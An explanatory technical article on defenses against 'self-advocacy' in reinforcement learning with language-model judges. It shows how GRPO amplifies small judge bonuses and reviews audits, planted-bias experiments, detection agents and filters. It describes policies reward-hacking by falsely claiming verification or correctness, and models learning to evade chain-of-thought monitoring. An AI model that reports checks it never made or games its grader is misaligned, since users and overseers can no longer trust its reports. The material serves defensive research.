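# Defenses against self-advocacy in reinforcement learning with language-model judges

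## What is self-advocacy, and why does a language-model judge reward it?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, a program can compute the score by comparing the result with a known solution or running the code against tests. No such program exists for medical advice or a research summary, so developers often use a second language model as the grader. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model whose scores serve as the reward is called the judge.

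Self-advocacy consists of statements in a response about its own quality, or about how it was checked, that raise the judge's score without improving the answer. Language-model judges tend to give responses with such statements higher scores than they deserve. A policy trained on those scores can learn to declare its answer complete, or to report a verification that never happened, because doing so earns reward.

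### From a judge's score to a change in the policy

In a training step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 16 per prompt. The judge scores each response, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. Because only the score relative to the group matters, a response that scores 0.90 becomes less likely if its group averages 0.95.

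The judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that usually belongs to one particular prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each prompt and label them by importance, with a weight of 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. In one version of their method the judge answers yes or no to each item, and the reward is

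score = (total weight of the items the judge marks as met) ÷ (total weight of all items).

The division keeps scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. In another version, the judge receives the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10.

Rubrics can also cover mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues phrase such items positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response without the mistake earns the item's weight. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights and divides the score by the total of the positive weights only, so a bad enough response can score below zero. Both kinds of rubric are written in ordinary language and share its ambiguity, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) stresses. The judge has to decide whether the response satisfies the rubric's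 wording.

### Substance, self-assessment and claimed check

Suppose the prompt asks how many days lie between 3 March and 17 May, and the policy writes:

> From 3 March to 3 April is 31 days, to 3 May another 30, and to 17 May another 14, which makes 75. I went through the days again on a calendar and got the same number. This answer is correct and complete.

The first sentence is the substance, which answers the question and which a reader can test. The second is a claimed check, a statement that something was verified, whether or not it was. The third is a self-assessment, a claim about how good, correct or complete the response is. Without the last two sentences, the reader would still have everything the question asked for.

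Such sentences differ in how honest they are. If the policy had no calendar, its claim to have checked is false. "This answer is correct" is true here, but it gives no evidence, and the policy could have written the same words under an answer of 74. A claim to have checked can also be true but unsupported, as when the policy did recount the days in reasoning that the judge never sees.

The policy might instead have written, "Counting by month, 28 days remain in March, April has 30 and 17 fall in May, again 75." This is a check that anyone can follow. Or it might have written, "I have not counted the first day; if you want both end dates, the number is 76." This is a limit of the answer that a reader planning a trip may need to know. Neither sentence is self-advocacy, because each makes the response better.

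A claim that raises the score is self-advocacy if it is false, or if it is true but unsupported, because the judge can't distinguish unsupported true claims from false ones. Defenses are hard to design because a first-person sentence about the answer can express honest doubt, report work that was actually done, or offer empty assurance, and a crude filter will catch all three.

### Why the judge pays, and why training finds out

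A rubric for the date question might have three items: the response gives 75 days (weight 1.0), shows the count (0.7), and verifies the result by a second method (0.3). The first sentence of the example alone earns 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. If the judge accepts the remark about the calendar as meeting the third item, the score rises by 0.15 to 1.00, even though the response contains no second method.

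Several things probably make this error easy to make. The judge receives the evidence and the claims about it in the same text. A sentence asserting that a criterion is met often resembles the criterion more closely than the work does. To verify the assertion, the judge would have to do the work itself, which takes computation and may be beyond its ability on a hard question. In ordinary writing, a report of a check is also a fair sign of care, but it stops being one once training rewards a model for producing such reports.

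Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list self-certification among the known preferences of language-model judges, next to a taste for length and for flattery. They write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias term covers everything other than quality that the judge systematically rewards, including self-advocacy. The noise term covers the judge's inconsistency. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes one source of inconsistency, changes in presentation that can lead a judge to score the same content differently.

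The training algorithm receives only the sum of quality, bias and noise. It moves the policy in the direction that raises the average score. This direction is the sum of the direction that raises average quality and the direction that raises average bias. Noise that averages to zero for every response contributes nothing in the long run, though it makes individual steps erratic. The algorithm does not separate quality from bias, and bias is much easier to raise. Better answers to hard questions require abilities the policy may not have, while a self-advocating claim takes one sentence of a kind many models already write occasionally.

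Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while true quality stays flat or falls. This fairly strict definition excludes runs where the answers improve while empty claims multiply, even though part of the reward already goes to the claims. *OPD Before RL* reports such an increase in practice, as claims of rubric compliance spread through one of its training runs.

Most training objectives also penalize drift from the starting model. Shan and Shao write this penalty as a constant times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a policy goes from making a claim in one response out of ten to making it in every response, and otherwise stays the same, its divergence from the starting model is ln 10, about 2.3 nats per response, regardless of length. A penalty large enough to prevent that change would also prevent much of the learning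 that developers want.

### The arithmetic of a small bonus

How hard the training pushes depends on the algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used one, turns scores into advantages, the numbers that set the direction and strength of the push on each response:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation).

Let the policy write eight responses of equal quality, so that all would receive the same score *q*. One of them contains a claim, and the judge gives it a bonus *b*. The group mean is then *q* + *b*/8. The response with the claim lies 7*b*/8 above the mean, and each of the others lies *b*/8 below it. The variance is the average of the squared deviations:

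[(7*b*/8)² + 7 × (*b*/8)²] ÷ 8 = 7*b*²/64,

and its square root, the standard deviation, is *b*√7/8. Dividing the deviations by it gives

with the claim: (7*b*/8) ÷ (*b*√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65
without it: (−*b*/8) ÷ (*b*√7/8) = −1/√7 ≈ −0.38.

The bonus cancels out, so the advantage is 2.65 whether the judge adds 0.15 or 0.001 for the claim. When nothing else separates the responses in a group, a tiny bias therefore affects training as strongly as a large one. GRPO applies a response's advantage to each of its tokens, so it reinforces the substance of the favored response as much as the claim. But the claim recurs across many prompts while the substance changes, so the reinforcement of the claim adds up.

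The formula that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive for right-or-wrong rewards also covers groups in which several responses make the claim, because only the split between two score values matters. For eight equally good responses it gives:

| Responses with the claim | Advantage of each with it | Advantage of each without it |
|---|---|---|
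| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Early in training, when few responses make a self-promoting claim, the main effect is to strongly reinforce those that do. Once the claim is common, the main effect is to penalize responses that lack it. A plain answer among seven boastful ones gets an advantage of −2.65, even if it is no worse than they are. When all eight responses make the claim, the advantages are zero, so the reward stops reinforcing the claim but does nothing to remove it.

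These figures vary slightly with the implementation. Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, one millionth by default in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* module. If the program adds that constant to the standard deviation, *b* would have to shrink to about three millionths before the advantage fell by half. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on how the standard deviation is defined. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives advantages of 2.47 and −0.35, and the bonus still cancels.

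The effect can also occur with rewards that don't come from a judge. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender whose reward for an item is the share of people who named it. Under GRPO's scaling, an item that one person out of 40 named can earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. The paper calls this a worst case rather than the typical outcome. The same is true of the effect of claims, since real groups seldom consist of eight equally good responses.

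Noise in the scores and differences in quality both enlarge the denominator. Suppose they give the scores in a group a standard deviation of 0.2 before any bonus. A claim worth 0.15 then adds, on average, about 0.64 to the advantage of the response containing it, while a claim worth 0.01 adds about 0.04, so the size of the bonus matters again. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that when scores lie close together, the division magnifies even very small differences to order one, whether or not the differences are meaningful.

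Dilution slows the learning of a claim but doesn't cancel it, because noise pushes in a different direction each time while the bonus always pushes the same way. Quality differences compete with the bonus while they last, but training tends to remove them. Once the policy answers a type of prompt about equally well every time, the claim can become the main remaining difference between its responses.

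An obvious remedy is to leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this in a variant known as Dr. GRPO, though its reason was that the division gives questions unequal weight in training. In the example, the claim's advantage then falls to 7*b*/8, or 0.13 for a bonus of 0.15, about a twentieth of what it was. Li and colleagues got better results without the division when their reward was noisy and finely graded, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a setting that switches it off. But the advantage is still positive, so the policy still moves toward the claim, in smaller steps.

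The size of a bonus may matter less than one would expect. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a judge and found that once the policy had discovered a bias, it spread at nearly the same speed for bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. They attribute the speed mainly to how hard the rewarded pattern is to write.

### Where a defense can act

Defenses therefore have to do more than shrink the judge's bonus for self-advocacy. Cutting it from 0.15 to 0.01 weakens the reinforcement of the claim about fifteenfold in a group with ordinary variation, but under GRPO it changes nothing in a group of otherwise equal responses. Defenses can also overcorrect. If the judge starts to subtract a little for any sentence about the answer itself, *b* turns negative, and in a group of eight otherwise equal responses, the only one that admits a doubt receives an advantage of −2.65.

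A defense can change any of the things that determine the judge's score. A developer can remove claims from the response before the judge sees it, or leave them in and add a separate reward for accurate self-assessments. The developer can also instruct the judge to give claims no credit, or have it run its own checks, such as solving the problem before it looks at the candidate's answer, so that it relies less on the response's claims. Another option is to train the judge on examples in which confident claims accompany wrong answers. Finally, the developer can change the rubric. The item "verifies the result by a second method" let the calendar sentence earn 0.15, and an item that asks for the second calculation and its result would give the judge specific work to look for in the response.

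## How is a defense tested while the policy keeps optimizing?

A developer who has changed the judge, the rubric or the text that reaches the judge can test the change in two ways. In a fixed-response test, the developer collects responses that a policy wrote before the defense existed, some of them wrong or padded with unsupported claims, and measures the false-positive rate, which is the share of these bad responses that the defended judge still accepts. In a continued-training test, the developer keeps training the policy against the defended reward and tracks how its answers change, which takes far more compute.

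A defense can do well on a fixed collection of responses and still fail during training, because a false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of bad response in the collection. Suppose the judge rejects 99% of the wrong responses every time, but the other 1% are all of one kind, which it accepts 90% of the time. The false-positive rate is then 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%, which looks excellent. But that kind is the only wrong response that earns reward, so training makes it more common. If it replaces all the other wrong responses, the false-positive rate rises to 90%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

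In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a judge with better test accuracy produced a worse policy when used in training. Their judges compared a mathematical answer with the known solution. They fine-tuned a small judge and tested it on answers that a rule-based checker had failed to recognize as correct. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 0.49 to 0.62, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 0.68 to 0.73. They then trained policies on a reward that used the judge's verdict whenever the rules rejected an answer. With the original judge, the policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks. With the fine-tuned judge, it reached 55.6 at its best, barely above the 55.0 achieved with the rules alone. A comparison with the rewards GPT-4o would have given showed that the policy had learned to exploit the fine-tuned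 judge.

### The judge–truth gap

A continued-training test needs a number to follow. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses the judge–truth gap, the judge's acceptance rate minus the true rate of correct answers. It depends on the false-positive rate and on the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that the judge rejects. The judge's acceptances consist of the correct responses it lets through and the wrong ones it lets through:

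acceptance rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate.

Take 1,000 responses and a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones:

| Situation | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
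| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 190 | 80 | 0.07 |
| After training | 0.20 | 0.90 | 190 | 720 | 0.71 |
| Same errors, easier questions | 0.90 | 0.90 | 855 | 90 | 0.045 |

The judge's acceptance rate rises from 27% to 91% between the first row and the second, but the policy gets no better at the task. The run would look very successful to a developer who watched only the reward.

The third row has the same compromised judge but almost no gap, because few wrong answers remain for it to accept. Zhou derives from the formula that the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, since the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1. A defense tested on questions the policy already answers well will therefore show a small gap even if it doesn't work.

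A small gap can also hide errors that cancel. If accuracy is 0.50 and the judge accepts 10% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the gap is zero. A defense that makes the judge stricter on all answers will shrink the gap partly by rejecting correct ones, so evaluations should report the two error rates separately.

### Who supplies the truth

Computing the gap requires a way to check correctness that doesn't rely on the training judge. Zhou uses a hidden answer key, and a program compares the policy's final answer to each question with the key. The key never appears in a prompt to the policy or the judge and never contributes to the reward, so the policy cannot train against it. Zhou built this audit for self-play experiments, in which one model both writes and judges the answers. If the judge accepts more answers while the number that match the key stays level, it is accepting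 more wrong answers.

Answer keys exist mostly for tasks where developers least need a language-model judge. They also fail to detect much self-advocacy. For example, a response that reaches the right number but falsely reports a second calculation still matches the key.

For open-ended tasks, a defense is usually tested with a reference judge that is stronger than the training judge and preferably from another model family, since related models may share weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and kept its verdicts out of the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

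The first test used fixed responses from the untrained policy. With the panel's majority as the reference, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

Every 25 steps during training, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and computed what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The fixed-response figures count all criteria and the training figures count only new credits, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Still, a developer could not have told from the fixed-response figures that only one judge's errors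 would keep growing during training.

Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with grading rubrics, support the panel's findings. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward from that judge kept rising.

The panel members are also language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues report that they agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, which leaves plenty of room for error. The unanimity rule also makes the count conservative, because a claim that persuades even one of the three members isn't counted. The measure is therefore more likely to undercount persuasive self-advocacy than other kinds of exploitation.

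The panel is also expensive, since it requires three calls to a frontier model for every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tried a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write responses, and computed how much less probable those responses were, per token, when the rubric was absent. The difference shrinks as the policy's responses without the rubric become more like those it writes with it. Over four runs, this signal had correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. A developer can use it to decide roughly when to stop a run, but not to identify which text the judge is scoring too high.

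### Selection as a cheap stand-in for training

Best-of-N selection imitates some of the pressure of training without updating the policy. The policy writes N responses to each question, the judge picks the one it scores highest, and the developer checks the picks against the correct answers. Suppose the policy cannot solve a question, and the judge accepts each wrong response with probability 0.05. The judge will then accept at least one of 16 independent responses with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

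Zhou applied this to 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and also judged them, while unit tests hidden from the judge determined whether each program was correct. The gap was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.588 when the judge chose among 16, but the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. A judge from the same family with nearly five times as many parameters still produced a gap of 0.378 on the same programs.

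Best-of-N selection can only find what the starting policy already writes. If a certain claim appears in one response out of 10,000, a set of 16 will almost never contain it, whereas training can amplify the claim once it has turned up. Best-of-N can therefore expose a weak defense with less compute than training, but a defense that passes still needs to be tested against a policy that changes during training.

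### CHERRL: a judge with a known bonus

In an ordinary run, nobody knows how much of the reward is bias or when the policy began to exploit it. Wang and colleagues, whose planted biases came up earlier, remove both uncertainties by constructing the reward from two parts. Their environment, CHERRL, has two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the response against the rubric. The other only reports whether a chosen feature is present:

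reward = clean score + *α* × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

In the main experiments, *α* was 0.5, half the range of the clean score. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable constraints. Each run rewarded one of four features: explicit self-praise, certain words, kind closing phrases, or a fixed layout.

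"Clean" means only that this score includes no planted bonus. The score comes from a language model and will have its own biases. To check it, two authors hand-graded responses from 24 sampled training steps, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues use two measurements to date the onset of hacking. The first is the average difference between reward and clean score. It equals 0.5 times the share of responses in which the judge found the feature, so a difference of 0.10 means one response in five. The second is the share of top-scoring responses (0.99 or more) whose wording matches a list of patterns typical of the feature. They smooth both measurements over five steps and look for the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try three for the first measurement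 and four for the second, which gives twelve dates. They take the most frequent date as the onset, and the earliest and latest as the bounds of an interval around it.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
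| VerInstruct | Closing phrases | none | – | – |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Fixed layout | none | – | – |

Self-praise emerged last on both datasets, although the bonus was available from the first step. Qwen3-4B produced acceptable self-praise 95% of the time when asked, so difficulty couldn't be the reason. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to self-praise being less common in successful responses. Over the first 60 steps, the odds of finding it in successful responses (clean score above 0.5) were 0.53 times the odds in unsuccessful ones. If 10% of the failures contained self-praise, for example, only about 5.6% of the successes did. Reinforcing good answers at that stage therefore favors responses without self-praise, and the bonus has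 to overcome that effect.

The explanation fits the six runs in the table, but that is a small sample, and the relation is less certain than it looks. Wang and colleagues say it also holds when they change the bonus. However, the two settings they compared, layout on VerInstruct and words on HealthBench, came out in the opposite order. With a bonus of 0.3, layout's onset was at step 316 and words' was at step 133, even though layout had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79) and should have come first. The order was also reversed with a bonus of 1.0. Layout is the hardest of the features for this policy to write, which may explain some of its delay.

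Even without a defense, a run stopped at step 400 would have shown no takeover by self-praise on either dataset. If a developer adds a defense, trains for 300 steps and sees no self-praise, the defense may be working, or the policy may not have learned to praise itself yet. To tell which, the developer needs to compare against an undefended run with the same policy and data, and train both past the point where self-praise takes over in the undefended run.

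It is harder to say how far past that point a test should run, because a smaller bonus delays the onset. On HealthBench, the onset for the rewarded words moved from step 70 with a bonus of 1.0 to step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. A defense that only reduces how much a claim raises the judge's score may cause the same delay, so that the policy takes up the claim after the test has ended.

After the policies learned to praise themselves, they got worse at their tasks. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Clean training raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The runs that rewarded words and closing phrases scored 44.4 and 43.2. On IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, the policies trained on VerInstruct scored 33.3 after clean training and 23.7 with the self-praise bonus.

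The damage did not show up on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 and its cleanly trained counterpart scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploited habits happen to be ones that evaluator rewards. An audit by a judge that also rewards self-praise would be worse than no audit, because it could make the damage look like an improvement.

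### Reading the training log for the onset

A developer without a planted bonus has only the log of steps, prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores. Wang and colleagues built an agent, RHDA, that tries to date the onset from the log alone. It samples early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often the suspected pattern occurs at various steps, and narrows the search around the point where the count rises.

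When the agent ran on Qwen3.5-plus, its estimates of the six onsets were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the layout run, where the change was gradual. It placed the two self-praise onsets at steps 482 and 454, while the reference steps were 478 and 460. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by totals of 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors that judged sampled steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs, including the run with self-praise on HealthBench. Self-praise in a single response can look like ordinary politeness, and it becomes noticeable only in comparison with earlier responses that lacked it.

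The agent costs about five US cents per log, so it is cheap to run alongside a defended policy. But it reads the log after the run is over. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The agent can also misidentify the cause of a change that it dates correctly. With a different underlying model, it dated self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but labeled it a formatting template.

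### Predicting exploitation before training

Long runs for every candidate defense are expensive, so it would help to know in advance which loopholes a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reason that training can reinforce a type of text only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this type × judge's acceptance rate for this type.

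This is the expected number of rewarded responses of that type per step at the start of training. A developer can estimate it before training by sampling from the policy and auditing the judge.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, for 300 steps of 256 responses each. Their seven judges compared the policy's answer with the correct one. The loopholes were 14 types of response that contain no solution, ranging from meaningless symbols to bare assertions that the answer is correct. These are cruder than self-praise attached to a real answer. The policy almost never wrote them on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers taught it to by mixing controlled amounts of examples into an earlier round of fine-tuning. They count a type as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted responses of that type is at least five percentage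 points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues then added six runs in which they planted only two types, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. In four more runs, a rule rejected one type outright, as a patch would. The table gives the number of runs in which each measure correctly named the first type to be exploited:

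| Runs | With exploitation | Exposure | Judge's acceptance alone | Policy's frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two types planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One type blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In one of the two-type runs, ranking the types by false-positive rate was misleading. The judge accepted 90% of responses that asserted correctness by alluding to a proof and 61% of those that asserted it by claiming expertise, so a fixed-response test would rate the first type as more dangerous. But the policy wrote the first type in 0.59% of its responses and the second in 2.13%, which gives exposures of 1.35 and 3.33. The claim of expertise took over at step 60, within the window of steps 44 to 153 that Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training.

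A defense aimed at one phrasing may only briefly delay exploitation. In two of the blocked runs, the researchers blocked the type of self-advocacy that had prevailed in the original run. Another type took its place, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

Problem difficulty mattered as much here as it does in the formula for the gap. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, seven showed exploitation only in the run with hard problems, and none showed it only in the run with easy problems. Few responses in a group earn a reward on hard problems, so each accepted fake received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on easy ones.

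Exposure predicts only which type the policy exploits first. In three of the two-type runs, the type with the higher acceptance rate overtook the type that had led early, after 10, 20 and 130 steps. The method also needs a list of suspected exploits, and the evidence comes from one small policy with planted habits. For claims that accompany genuine solutions, a developer would have to replace the acceptance rate with an estimate of the extra score a claim brings. Lyu and colleagues did not test that version.

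Their results do give a rough idea of how long a test should run. Across the main runs, the onset fell almost in proportion to exposure:

ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure).

At an exposure of 3, the formula puts the onset near step 90. If a defense cuts the judge's acceptance of that text to a tenth of what it was, exposure falls to 0.3 and the estimated onset moves to around step 970, far beyond a 300-step test. The later estimate extrapolates well past the data, since no first exploitation occurred at an exposure below 1.92. It may also be too pessimistic, because a defense that pushes the judge's acceptance of the text below its group's average makes the text rarer with training instead of slowing its spread.

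## Can self-assessments and claimed checks be removed before grading?

A developer can filter self-assessments and claimed checks out of a response before the judge reads it, so the judge can't reward them. The policy still writes these claims, and the training algorithm still updates the policy on the whole response, but the score depends only on the text that remains.

The hard part is deleting only the claims. If the answer to the date question contains all the sentences discussed earlier, a good filter would delete the remark about the calendar and the assurance of correctness, but keep both counts and the note about including both end dates.

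### Passing on only the final answer

In the simplest filter, the policy writes its final answer between markers, and a program passes only that text to the judge. For the date question, the judge receives "75". The filter removes both claims, but it also removes the two counts and the note, so the judge can no longer give the 0.7 that the rubric offered for showing the work. If the user had asked the policy to review its answer and say how sure it was, the filter would remove that too. Because the removed text doesn't affect the score, training does nothing to keep it accurate or clear.

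This filter only helps when the answer is short. If a user describes symptoms and asks what to do, the answer is several paragraphs of advice, and the policy can write its assurances between the markers. A developer can prevent this by allowing only a number, a date or an option letter there, but tasks with such answers seldom need a language-model judge.

### Deleting sentences

For longer answers, a developer can delete individual sentences with a keyword filter, which drops every sentence that contains a listed expression such as "verified" or "complete". The filter is predictable and takes little compute, and a developer can also use it to flag claims of rubric compliance without deleting them. But because it ignores meaning, it would drop "the reaction is complete when the solution turns blue" from a chemistry answer and keep any claim that avoids the listed words.

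A classifier, a model trained to label sentences as claims or substance, can take meaning into account. But most sentences in a long response are substance, so even a low error rate can remove a lot of text the judge should see. Suppose a response has 40 sentences, one of them a claim, and the classifier catches 95% of claims while wrongly flagging 3% of other sentences. On average it deletes 0.95 claims and 1.17 sentences of substance per response, so more than half of what it deletes is substance. Caveats are probably most at risk, since "I have not counted the first day" looks a lot like "I have counted every day".

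A rewriting model can produce a new version of the response without the claims. Unlike deletion, this can separate a claim from substance in the same sentence. But the judge then grades a text that the policy didn't write. The rewriting model may raise the policy's score by correcting a mistake, or lower it by dropping a detail. It may also turn a claim into a fact, such as by shortening "I compared this with current guidelines" to "this agrees with current guidelines". A developer can estimate how much rewriting distorts scores by running the model on responses without claims and measuring how much their scores change.

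### Hiding the chain of thought

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before their response. A developer can show the judge only the response. This removes any claims the policy makes while reasoning, but the judge still sees every claim in the response.

Hiding the chain of thought from the judge can make claimed checks harder to assess. If the policy counted the days again in its reasoning and says so in its response, only a judge that sees both can confirm the claim. A developer who wants to reward real checks can require the policy to show them in the response, or can give the judge a log of the policy's tool use.

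OpenAI recommends hiding the chain of thought for a different reason. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives initial guidelines for training runs of its most capable models. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. In such monitoring, a separate system reads the reasoning and flags signs of misbehavior. This can work because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out, the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intent to misbehave. If a grader scored the reasoning too, training would favor reasoning that looks good to the grader, and the signs could vanish while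 the misbehavior continued.

The guideline is easy to break by accident. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitoring, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

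An ungraded chain of thought can help indirectly against self-advocacy. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Similarly, if a policy plans in its reasoning to report a check it hasn't made, a monitor has evidence that the report is false.

That evidence may not last, because training still changes the chain of thought when it's hidden from the judge. GRPO applies its advantage to the reasoning too, so reasoning that tends to precede well-scored responses becomes more common. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable.

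### RLR3: extracting a value and checking it by program

The strictest filter reduces the response to single values, which a program then checks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei built a reward of this kind, RLR3, for vision-language tasks, in which a model answers questions about an image such as a chart or a geometry diagram. RLR3 hides the correct answer and the image from the scoring model, but not the policy's claims, so it is only indirectly relevant to self-advocacy.

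Each question has its own rubric. Some criteria are verifiable, which means that a program can check them, for instance that the response gives a departure time of 18:15. Scoring such a criterion takes two steps:

1. A language model, the extractor, reads the question's text, the response and a description of the criterion, and copies out the value that the response gives. It sees neither the image nor the correct value, and its prompt tells it not to judge whether the value is right.
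2. A program compares the extracted value with the correct one and returns the score.

An extractor given the correct time might report 18:15 whatever answer the response contained. If given the image, it might read the time from it and report an answer that wasn't in the response.

Under one of the design rules, the extractor must return a value stated in the response, never a verdict about it. Yu and colleagues therefore rule out criteria that have the extractor answer true or false and then have the program check for "true". For the date question, a developer could ask for the number of days but not for whether the response verifies its result. To report verification, the extractor would have to decide whether the remark about the calendar counts, and the program would only record that decision.

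The remaining criteria, which Yu and colleagues call fuzzy, require judgment, for instance about whether the response means the same as a reference text. For these, a language-model judge reads the whole response and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. About 39% of the criteria in the data used to train the scoring model were fuzzy, and on those a claim can sway the judge as it can in any other rubric. RLR3 limits the damage by setting the whole reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion, so a claim that earns credit on an additional criterion cannot make up for the failure.

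The same language model both extracts and judges, and it needed training for the job. Training raised its agreement with the combined labels of several frontier models from 71.7% of criteria to 95.0%.

Yu and colleagues then audited this scoring model in a fixed-response test. They took 1,000 ordinary responses and constructed 1,000 abnormal ones, 250 of each of four kinds: responses that discuss the problem without giving a final answer, responses that are off topic, responses with a plausible wrong answer, and adversarial responses designed to win undeserved credit. They scored all of them with the full method and with parts of it switched off. The last four columns give false-positive rates:

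| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changes from row to row, so a developer who tested only on those would see no reason to hide anything or to use a program. On abnormal responses, the full method has the lowest false-positive rate in every column, but the differences are modest. The 250 responses of each kind have roughly 800 criteria in total, so a rate of 18% has a standard error of at least 1.4 percentage points. The smallest differences may therefore be due to chance.

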